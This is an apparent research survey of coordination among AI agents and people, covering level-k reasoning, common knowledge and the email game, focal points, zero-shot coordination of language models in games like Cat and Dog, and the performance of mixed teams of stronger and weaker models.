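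The failures in the matrix game follow from how each order responds to a clash. An order-0 agent expects its partner to repeat its last choice, so it switches. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two order-1 agents therefore both stay and clash again, while two agents of even order both switch and clash on the other option. Seeing counts of the partner's past choices helped the even-order pairs a little. After many switches, the totals for the two options are nearly equal, so an agent has no clear reason to prefer either one and sometimes breaks the pattern by chance.

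The paper calls the successful pairs "aligned", meaning that the agents are one order apart. Pairs of equal order count as misaligned, so the advice to align the agents' orders means making them differ by one. The experiment used only orders 0, 1 and 2, so it can't show whether agents need to be exactly one order apart or whether any odd difference would work, as the level-k model implies.

The coordination thesis concerns equally powerful agents whose assumptions differ in one respect. Two drivers who can both reason two steps pass safely if one expects an order-0 partner and the other an order-1 partner, but they collide if both expect an order-0 partner. In the experiment, which used agents of the same general capability, pairs with different assumptions about their partner scored 75 and pairs with identical assumptions scored 0, so even the weaker form of the thesis is false for this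 task. A difference does not guarantee success, though, since the pair of orders 0 and 2 also failed.

The effect depends on each choice having one clearly right reply. The researchers repeated the matrix game with three options, so that any choice by the partner had two fitting replies, and made the model's output more random. When agents saw only their partner's last choice, pairs of orders 0 and 2 now averaged about 65 points and pairs of orders 1 and 2 only about 54, compared with 50 for choosing at random. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

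### Estimating the partner's order

An agent that could work out its partner's reasoning order could choose its own to differ by one. The adaptive agent in the same study models three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2.

1. Each imaginary partner predicts what the real one will do next.
2. The agent adopts one of the three predictions and chooses the move that fits it.
3. It then sees what the real partner did and marks down every imaginary partner that was wrong.

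The researchers tried two rules for the second step. Follow-the-Leader uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest past mistakes. Hedge gives each imaginary partner a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after each mistake, and picks a partner's prediction at random in proportion to the weights. If one of the three partners has made a single mistake and the others none, Hedge still uses that partner's prediction about 16% of the time.

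| Adaptive agent and partner | Matrix game, last choice | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-Leader with fixed orders | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a copy | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Hedge with fixed orders | 70.0–73.3 | 6.0–8.2 | 8.1–10.1 | 46.0–57.6 |
| Hedge with a copy | 68.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

Both versions did nearly as well with fixed-order partners as an agent set to the right order from the start. In the matrix game, Follow-the-Leader lost just one round, and only with order-1 partners. It probably starts by using the order-0 prediction, which leads to the right move with order-0 and order-2 partners but not order-1 partners.

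Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored zero when paired in the matrix game. Each at first expects the other to switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that its partner is the kind that stays, so both switch. Both expectations have now been wrong equally often, so the cycle repeats. Two identical agents that learn from the same history by the same deterministic rule always revise their opinions at the same time. Hedge avoids this cycle because its random choices soon make the two agents act differently.

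Randomness may account for most of the coordination in this case. Two agents with no model of each other could toss a coin each round until their choices differ, and then keep those choices. They would fail in one round on average and score about 70, slightly more than two Hedge agents. Modelling the partner's order is more useful when the partner follows a fixed rule instead of tossing a coin.

As a harder test, the researchers also paired their agents in Overcooked with two agents of other designs, a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards. The adaptive agents mostly classed both as order 0. Averaged over many kinds of partner, the two adaptive agents took 48.1 and 49.2 steps, against 56.0 for the best fixed-order agent. The agent trained by reinforcement learning took 49.1, so in this kitchen it coordinated about as well as the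 adaptive agents without estimating its partners' orders.

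## When agents lack a shared convention or common knowledge

Agents that play many rounds can find a pattern that works by chance and then keep to it, as the adaptive agents did in the matrix game. When they have only one chance to act, each has to predict what the other will do. Two equally able agents may fail at this because neither is sure what the other knows, or because they follow different conventions.

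### Common knowledge

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives the example of two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, who climb a mountain by different routes. Each carries half the camping gear, so they must spend the night in the same place. They have agreed to sleep at the top, or in a hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it.

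The storm is now shared knowledge, because everyone in the group knows about it. If Bertram texts a warning and Agnes confirms, each also knows that the other knows, which makes it shared knowledge to depth two. Common knowledge requires this to continue without end, so that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A public event can create common knowledge at once. If the hikers had been standing together when the thunder started, each would have seen the other hear it.

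Text messages over an unreliable network can never guarantee that the hikers will meet at the hut. Suppose some number of messages were just enough to make going there safe. Whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. If it didn't, too few messages got through, and the other hiker may still go to the top. The sender therefore can't safely go to the hut, which contradicts the assumption.

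This proof rules out only certainty. Most people would probably accept a small risk and go to the hut after a confirmation or two.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which even players who are willing to take risks fail to act together, however many messages they exchange. The version below uses the payoffs from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014). Two generals, North and South, must each decide whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be weak or strong. A general who attacks a strong enemy always loses 2 points. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are as follows.

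| | South attacks | South holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **North attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **North holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only North learns whether the enemy is weak. If the enemy is weak, her computer automatically sends South a message, South's computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a probability ε, say 10%, of being lost. Each general then sees how many messages his or her own computer sent and decides what to do.

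1. If North's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so she holds back.
2. If South has received nothing, either the enemy is strong (a 50% chance at the outset) or the enemy is weak and the first message got lost (5%). The enemy is therefore strong with probability 50/55, or 91%, and South holds back.
3. Suppose North's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost (10%) or it arrived and the reply got lost (90% of 10%, or 9%). The message is therefore the one that got lost with probability 10/19, or 53%, and in that case South holds back, by step 2. Even if South is sure to attack in the other case, attacking earns North 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58 points on average. She holds back.
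4. Suppose South has received one message and his confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would leave North in the position described in step 3. South holds back too.

The same argument applies to every further message, so neither general ever attacks, even on a more reliable network. If only one message in a million got lost, the computers would send about a million messages on average. But each general would still think it slightly more likely that their last message was lost than that the reply to it was, because a reply can get lost only if the message it answers has arrived. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic timing and in some arrangements with more than two players.

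The confirmations cause the trouble. If North's computer sent one message and South's never replied, North could attack whenever the enemy was weak, and South could attack whenever he got the message. North would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average against a weak enemy, and neither general would want to deviate. Confirmations give both generals more information, but they also give North a reason for doubt whenever no reply comes.

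The result also depends on the payoffs. Attacking is worthwhile only if a general is more than two thirds sure that the other will attack a weak enemy, because the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 2. In step 3, North can be at most 47% sure. If the loss from attacking alone were only half a point, the required confidence would fall to one third, the induction would stop, and the generals could coordinate.

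*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker et al., 2016) uses a graded form of common knowledge to describe such cases. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does so, and so on. In data from earlier experiments, people's choices fitted a model in which they take the risky action with a probability equal to the highest common p-belief they perceive. This model fitted better than three others, including one with a fixed order of reasoning. People therefore seem to respond to how close they are to common knowledge, even if they never work through the endless series of beliefs.

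### Why generals who think less can coordinate

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would hold back after exchanging a great many messages. Strzalecki explains this intuition by limiting how far they reason. If a general of order 0 always attacks, a general of order 1 attacks unless his or her computer has sent nothing. In the level-k model, North attacks at order k once her computer has sent more than k/2 messages, which means three messages at order 4 and 51 at order 100. Every two extra steps of reasoning make her wait for one more message, and a perfect reasoner never attacks.

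If the generals expect a mixture of lower orders, as in the cognitive-hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, the number of messages they need stops growing. Suppose the average order is 1.5 and ε is still 10%. An order-2 North expects South to be of order 0 with probability 40%. If her first message has had no reply, she thinks South will attack with probability 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.4, or 68%, which is just enough for her to attack. At order 3 and above, she gives order 0 less weight, so she waits for one confirmation. South attacks after one message at every order above 0. No general of any order needs more than one message from the other side, and against a weak enemy both attack at least 81% of the time.

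More generally, Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is enough for generals of every order to attack, if deep reasoners give enough weight to partners well below their own level. This remains true if up to a third of the generals have no limit on their reasoning and know how common such generals are. An unlimited reasoner who expects mostly limited partners also attacks, so the generals' beliefs about each other matter more than their own limits.

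Whether any general attacks depends on how order-0 generals are assumed to behave. If order-0 generals never attack, nobody does. If they toss a coin, as many level-k studies assume, higher-order generals don't attack either, because a 50% chance of support is below the required two thirds. Strzalecki's result requires order-0 generals to attack more than two thirds of the time, or at least to attack reliably after some fixed number of messages.

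In an experiment that Colin Camerer reported in 2003, people played a similar game that capped the number of messages. At first, few refused to attack, and nobody refused after six or more messages. As they played more rounds with changing partners, they demanded more messages before attacking, until even the maximum was not enough. They may have come to understand the game better or learned that their partners were more cautious than they had thought. Either way, their behaviour moved towards Rubinstein's prediction with experience, and they lost the gains from attacking.

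Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, applies the same idea to other attack games, which economists use to study runs on a currency. Limited depth predicts the main experimental results, including the difference in how people behave with public and private information, which standard equilibrium theory gets wrong.

### When stopping early is expensive

A game with harsher penalties gave the opposite result. Bolander and colleagues asked 802 people to imagine two coworkers who arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. If both arrive before 9:00, meeting in the canteen for coffee is best. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

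Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00, so the office is safer. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and chooses the office for that reason, so the office is safer for them too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time back to 8:10. The only plan that never leads to a mismatch is for both to go to the office every time.

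In the main experiment, 680 people played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each player started with $10. In each round, a fully confident player lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they went to different places. Two players who always went to the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80 after ten rounds, but players kept only $2.36 on average. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and losing money hardly changed this. When asked afterwards what arrival time would make it safe to go to the canteen, fewer than 4% correctly answered that none would.

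Limited reasoning did much more damage here because the players stood to lose far more than they could gain. Two players who go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00 miss each other in one round out of six, and they risk $9.21 to gain a cent. In the email game, a general risks 2 points to gain 1. Reasoning perfectly wouldn't necessarily have helped one player on her own, either. At 8:10 her colleague almost certainly goes to the canteen, so the only consistently safe plan would leave her alone in her office.

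### Focal points and zero-shot coordination

Even if everything about a game is common knowledge, players may fail to coordinate because several solutions are equally good. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often choose an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not agree on a place beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. The station has no advantage except that each person expects the other to think of it. However, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that a tiny difference between the players' payoffs can cause large coordination failures even when there is a focal point.

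Independently developed AI agents face the same difficulty in zero-shot coordination, where they must work together without any prior contact or joint training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, describe the usual way to measure it, which is to compare an agent's score when paired with itself (self-play) with its score when paired with separately developed agents (cross-play). If the self-play score is high and the cross-play score is low, the agent has probably settled on a convention that its partners don't share.

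Designers may agree in advance on general principles, but not on a plan for the particular game. One such principle, called other-play, rules out plans that would fail if the partner had swapped the labels of two interchangeable options. Identical agents can also fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo driverless cars that met at a narrow passage and each tried to yield to the other. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but two cars that both yield get stuck.

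### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on several small games, including one in which a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and chooses one action. Unless she ends the game, Bob then sees whether a light is on. If she removed the wall, he also sees the animal. The players share all rewards.

| Player | Action | Joint reward |
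|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall | −5 |
| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

The light can mean "cat" when it is on and "dog" when it is off, or the reverse. Either convention earns 10 points if both players follow it, but if they follow opposite ones, Bob always guesses wrongly and they lose 10. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5 points. If Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob shares her convention, using the light earns 20q − 10 points on average. This beats removing the wall only if q is above 75%. With a stranger, q is 50%, because nothing in the rules favours either convention.

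Two players with opposite conventions can be equally capable and differ only in this assumption, yet they score 20 points less than a pair with the same convention. The weaker form of the coordination thesis therefore holds for signalling in this game, although it failed in the task where agents had to choose different options.

The researchers told the models that they would be scored with independently developed partners, but pairs of different models still often scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. In its written reasoning, Gemini found no inherent reason to prefer either convention and identified removing the wall as safe. It then tried for 10 points, matching the first option, "on", with the first animal, "cat". GPT-5.2's reasoning treated "light on = dog" as the natural convention, on the grounds that a light is an active warning, and included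 no mention of declining to guess.

Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently, so it did well when paired with itself. Several other models didn't have a usable convention. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was.

The researchers also told some models that their partner was a copy of themselves, in case each model had its own stable idea of what was natural. This made matters worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. The models acted as if they and their copies shared a convention when they did not.

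The same problem appeared in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The player receiving a hint often assumed they should play every hinted card, but the player giving it was not following that rule.

### Small models that found the safe policy

Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than Qwen3-14B, even though it has about a trillion parameters. Greater general capability therefore doesn't reliably make a model better at recognising that no convention exists.

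Hayler and colleagues do not establish why the small models did better. The larger models were often reluctant to give up the 5 points and justified a convention that avoided doing so. But thinking less does not alone explain the small models' success, because their choices became much worse when the researchers turned off their reasoning. The small models also may not have understood the game well, since both removed the wall less often when the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" or translated the rules into German, although neither change affected the payoffs. When they believed they were playing a copy, their rate of removing the wall after seeing a dog fell from over 95% to about 50%.

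Longer reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 points at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often invented a shared convention. Newer models improved by very different amounts, as measured by how often they removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
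| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the older GPT-5.2, whereas Google's models improved. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own convention, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in every game of a later test, which it could do only by removing the wall each time.

### Shared principles in the prompt

Since designers may agree on general principles, Hayler and colleagues added some to every model's prompt. Under these principles, models should avoid any signalling convention they could replace with an equivalent one and any assignment of roles they could reverse. Four models from different companies then played five games of Cat and Dog in each of the 16 combinations of Alice and Bob. Every game ended with 5 points, up from an average of 3.3 without the principles. When the models instead saw examples of good coordination in other games, the average was 4.3 and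 some combinations still lost points.

In other tests, models wrote a program for both roles before the game. The researchers paired these programs in three ways and averaged the scores over five models.

| Programs for Alice and Bob | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| One program plays both | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Programs by two different models | −0.5 | 4.5 |

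Without the principles, almost every program worked well with itself, but many failed with others. Programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote separately averaged −7.5 together. Many programs used the order of the words as a focal point but disagreed about the order. Some matched "cat" with "on" because they put both first in their lists, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". Even agents that agree on alphabetical order may fail if they read the rules in different languages, because the German word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*). Agents exploring a maze have a similar problem if they use different coordinate systems.

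Such focal points can help when everyone notices the same one. Another game had two conventions worth 10 each and a safe choice worth 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 because nearly all matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. The shared principles lowered this average to 7.1. A focal point can also conflict with the payoffs. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow on it, Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

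The principles did the most harm when agents had time to create a convention. In a ten-round game much like Cat and Dog, players can reveal the answer in an early round, learn what the signal means and then use it. Without the principles, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points when paired with itself. With them, it revealed the answer every time and scored 50. In another game, two agents had to take turns on a fragile bridge. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast collapsed the bridge less often but got stuck more often. One agent had to go first, even if the choice of which one was arbitrary, but each waited for the other.

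An automated search found a shorter principle, that agents should prefer actions that still make sense if their partner interprets them in any of several plausible ways. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play more than the handwritten rules did. The researchers still consider the balance between too much caution and too much reliance on conventions an open problem.

### What one word can change

Agents that can talk before acting can agree on a plan instead of guessing. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only for a player who thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will join. If the others decide independently and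 are equally likely to join, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, from four model families. Without messages, they never hunted the stag. They all hunted hares, which is also an equilibrium, but each player got 3 points a round when 10 were available. In another version, each group had two pairs of models from the same family. These players chose the stag 52.2% of the time without messages. They averaged 17.9 points over three rounds, compared with 9 for a group that only hunts hares, but their scores varied widely because some hunted the stag while others did not.

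The researchers then let each player broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing. Stag hunting rose from 0% to 96.7% in the groups of four different families and from 52.2% to 100% in the groups of pairs. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern. All these models are old now, so the 0% baseline may not apply to current ones.

The words worked better than the generals' emails partly because every player saw all four words at the same time, so nobody had to wonder whether a message had arrived. Once all four players had signalled the stag, none could gain by hunting a hare.

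Messages were less helpful when players could gain by breaking their word. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four players could contribute tokens to a common pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. A contributor therefore got back only 0.4 of each token, and players could also pay to punish each other. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the players' tokens but cut their average payoff from 184 to 128, because other players exploited and punished those who signalled cooperation. When the researchers quadrupled the pot instead, contributors got back the whole of each token and lost nothing by keeping their word. Players who exchanged messages then contributed everything.

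## How teams of stronger and weaker models perform

The stag hunters needed only one word each to agree, but most joint work takes a longer conversation, in which a weaker partner may misread a plan or a stronger one may fail to explain it. Researchers study these problems with mixed teams, whose members run on different models.

A mixed team often does better than a team of copies of its weakest member and worse than a team of copies of its strongest. This is only weak evidence of how well the team coordinates, because a weak member lowers the team's total ability. A fairer benchmark is the average of the members' scores when each works only with copies of itself. If the mixed team scores below that average, mixing has hurt performance by more than the weaker members' lack of ability explains.

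### Two agents with half a map each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. They gave two agents copies of the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns, but could move only one square at a time, and only if both agreed.

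A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that ends no closer than it started scores 0. If the shortest route is eight squares long and the agents stop two squares from the goal, they score 0.75. The researchers also gave a single agent either the full map or both partial maps, to measure how well each model handled mazes alone.

About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. About a third of them did worse when the information was split over two maps, and almost all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this last drop the collaboration gap. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it scored 0.39 on average and reached the goal in 1% of runs. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88. The drop was especially large in distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger models.

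Some failures came from notation. In one run, two copies of Grok 3 described squares by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the difference wasn't obvious. As with the light in the Cat and Dog game, neither convention is better, but here the agents could have resolved the difference by asking.

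Models differ in how well they establish common ground, as the opening messages of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini show. o3 defined its coordinates, gave the location of the start, and asked for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no way of naming squares. Across 53 pairings, those that established more common ground tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the models' strength and family. It could still have another cause, because pairs weren't randomly assigned to establish more or less common ground.

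### Why it matters who opens

When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair's benchmark was 0.64, halfway between 0.88 and 0.39. The pair beat it with a score of 0.77 when o3, the stronger model, sent the first message, and roughly matched it with 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

This is probably because each model copies its partner's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 still suggested a coordinate system, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and planned only the next step or so. When o3 opened, GPT-4.1 mini adopted its coordinates.

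Other pairs followed the same pattern. In ten of them, the two models' scores when paired with their own copies differed by more than 0.4. These ten pairs averaged 0.73 when the stronger model opened and 0.62 when the weaker one did, against an average benchmark of 0.65. In this task, a wide capability gap does little harm beyond the effect of the weaker model's lack of skill, and the pair can beat the benchmark if the stronger model opens.

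The pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the one exception among the ten. It scored 0.54 when Pro opened and 0.58 when Flash-Lite did. Flash-Lite did better with the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 0.71 when Flash opened and 0.61 when Flash-Lite did. Davidson and colleagues noticed Pro wrote very short messages, which copies of Pro could follow but a weaker partner could not.

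To save money, the researchers used the effect of the opening in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weak one then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models that did the rest. o3 could see only its own half of the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have told them the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, and the longer the weak models had already been talking, the less it helped.

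### Three agents in a survival world

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ALEM, a game world in which three agents explore, mine, trade, make tools and fight monsters. It is more demanding than a maze, which gives two agents one problem and plenty of time to discuss it. An agent can do some tasks in ALEM alone, but others require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, or one agent to finish what another started shortly before.

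The agents can send messages, and each is a warrior, forager or miner. On the hardest setting, an agent that attempts another role's special task succeeds only 10% of the time. The researchers separately report the share of the available reward that a team earns on ordinary "base" tasks and on coordination tasks.

They first tested 13 models in teams whose agents all ran the same model. In the hardest setting, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 13.8% of the base reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward. A team of GPT-5.4 agents earned 11.8% and 4.2%, so it was nearly as good at ordinary tasks but much worse at coordination.

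The researchers then tested six mixed teams in the same setting. The table shows each team's coordination score next to its benchmark, and the difference between its base score and the base-task benchmark.

| Warrior / forager / miner | Coordination benchmark | Mixed team's coordination | Change in base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B / Gemma 4 26B / Gemma 4 31B | 7.2 | 5.9 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.4 / Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | +2.0 |
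| Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.4 / Qwen3.6-27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 / Gemma 4 31B / Qwen3.6-27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemma 4 26B / Gemma 4 31B | 11.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B / Gemma 4 31B / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 8.6 | +1.0 |

All six teams scored below their benchmark on coordination tasks, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six scored above it on base tasks, and the average change was a gain of 1.1 points. A team earns the reward for an achievement as soon as any member unlocks it, so one competent member may be enough for a base task, while a coordination task needs several agents to follow the same plan.

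Each of the last three teams in the table coordinated worse than a team made up entirely of its weakest coordinator, although the difference in the final row was tiny. So one member's lack of ability can't explain their poor coordination.

Communication is a plausible source of mixed teams' coordination problems. When the researchers stopped agents from sending messages, the uniform Gemini team's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, and the Gemma 4 31B team's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with the timing of joint actions, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Tessera and colleagues suggest that members of a mixed team may have to reconcile different communication habits and planning horizons, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

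### Chance and role assignment in ALEM

The researchers ran each mixed team and the all-Gemini team on only ten seeds, and the all-Gemma team on 20. Each seed generates a different world. The 95% confidence interval for the all-Gemini team's coordination score runs from 13.5% to 21.5%. With that much variation, a loss of one to three points for a single team could easily be due to chance.

All six teams scored below their benchmarks, which is more persuasive, but the six results are not independent. Two of the teams contain the same models in different roles, and four of the benchmarks include Gemini's uniform score. If luck had raised that score by three points, those four benchmarks would each be a point too high. Tessera and colleagues call their results initial evidence.

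Those two teams with the same models also show how much roles may matter. The team scored 5.0% with Gemini as warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as miner, a difference larger than the average loss from mixing. Role assignment doesn't affect a uniform team, because the same model plays all three roles. Three different models can fill the roles in six ways, and the researchers tried two of these for one set of models and one for each of the others. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from assigning models to the wrong roles, which a designer could fix by testing other arrangements.

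### When the weaker model writes the answer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a team's weakest member limits its performance. Their strong models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their weak ones were a version of Qwen with about half a billion parameters and a version of Llama with about one billion. On school mathematics and short programming tasks, a guide model wrote an outline and a solver model turned it into an answer. The third task was planning delivery routes, where one model proposed routes and the other checked them.

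| Guide and solver | Mathematics | Programming | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and strong | 79.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Weak and weak | 52.0% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Strong and weak | 45.0% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Strong and weak, with adapted guidance | 64.0% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
| Strong and weak, with adapted guidance and stored examples | 69.0% | 46.0% | 81.3% |

Surprisingly, weak solvers did worse with a strong guide than with a weak one. Wang and colleagues argue that a strong model's reasoning overloads a weak one, which then skips or misreads important steps. In their example, a weak solver has to find the area of a rectangle whose length is 8 cm and whose width is 3 cm less. It answers 25 with a strong guide and 64 with a weak one. The correct answer is 40, so the example shows a strong guide failing to help, but not a weak guide doing better.

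The researchers also tested too few problems to establish that strong guides do harm. They used 50 mathematics, 50 programming and 20 routing problems, and gave no confidence intervals. For one pair of models, a score near 50% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The much larger difference between 45% and 79% is better evidence that a good plan can't make up for a solver that is unable to carry it out. But this limit depends on the division of labour, because a team that let the strong model write the final answer would not have to rely on the weak one to do so.

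Their remedy is to match the guidance to the weak model's apparent understanding.

1. The weak model attempts the problem, with up to three similar solved problems from a store of past successes.
2. The system scores the attempt for signs of confusion, such as scattered vocabulary, words like "maybe" and missing logical connections.
3. If the score is 2 or less, the strong model only checks and corrects the work. Between 2 and 3.5, it offers a general approach. Above 3.5, it breaks the problem into small steps.
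4. The process repeats until the strong model accepts the answer or the rounds run out. The system stores successful solutions for later use.

This raised the mathematics score by 24 points, to 69%. A weak model asked to reason step by step without a partner scored 51%. However, the guided model also got feedback and further attempts, averaging between 2.5 and 2.9 rounds per mathematics problem. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the guidance and how much from trying again.

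Two details of the paper add to the doubt. Wang and colleagues lower the thresholds in later rounds and describe this as withdrawing help, but under their rule a lower threshold triggers more help. An attempt that scores 3.0 gets a general approach in the first round and small steps in the fourth. They also describe the starting figures of 45.0%, 36.5% and 65.0% as the results of weak models working alone, but elsewhere they give the same figures for weak models with strong guides, so it is unclear what the remedy improved on.

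### A capability gap or just a different model

Members of a mixed team differ in capability, but they may also explain, plan and agree differently because their developers trained them differently. The maze results make it possible to separate the effects of capability and training, because some models worked both with a weaker model from the same company and with a similarly weak one from another. The numbers in brackets are the scores each model achieved with copies of itself. The other two numbers are the pair's scores when the stronger model opened and when the weaker model opened.

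| Stronger model | Weaker partner, same company | Weaker partner, other company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (0.55) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39): 0.50, 0.42 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36): 0.35, 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.36): 0.71, 0.61 | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39): 0.58, 0.47 |
| Grok 3 mini (0.90) | Grok 3 (0.41): 0.77, 0.72 | GPT-4.1 mini (0.39): 0.74, 0.42 |

The capability gap is about the same within each row, but the pair from the same company always scored higher. Most of these figures have a margin of error between 0.04 and 0.11, so the 0.77 and 0.74 in the last row are practically equal. Still, the consistent pattern across rows suggests that combining models from different companies can lower a pair's score even when the capability gap stays the same.

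Models that score about equally with their own copies can do worse when paired with each other. o3 and GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI, scored 0.88 and 0.86 with their own copies and about 0.85 together, so mixing them barely lowered the score. Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, from different companies, scored 0.41 and 0.39 with their own copies. Together they scored 0.42 when Grok 3 went first but only 0.16 when GPT-4.1 mini did, and in that order they never reached the goal.

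Pairing models from different developers doesn't always hurt performance. Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 or 0.83 together, depending on which model started, against a benchmark of 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with its own copies, but 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash started and 0.90 when Grok 3 mini did. Its low score with copies is partly an artefact of the grading, because two copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately and the automatic grader counted this as a failure.

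In ALEM, the all-Gemma team had the smallest coordination loss, although its members' individual scores ranged from 3.2% to 9.5%. The team of GPT-5.4, Gemma and Qwen had a narrower range, from 4.2% to 8.8%, but its coordination loss was more than twice as large. Again, whether the models share an origin seems to matter more than the gap between their scores, though two teams are too few to settle the question.

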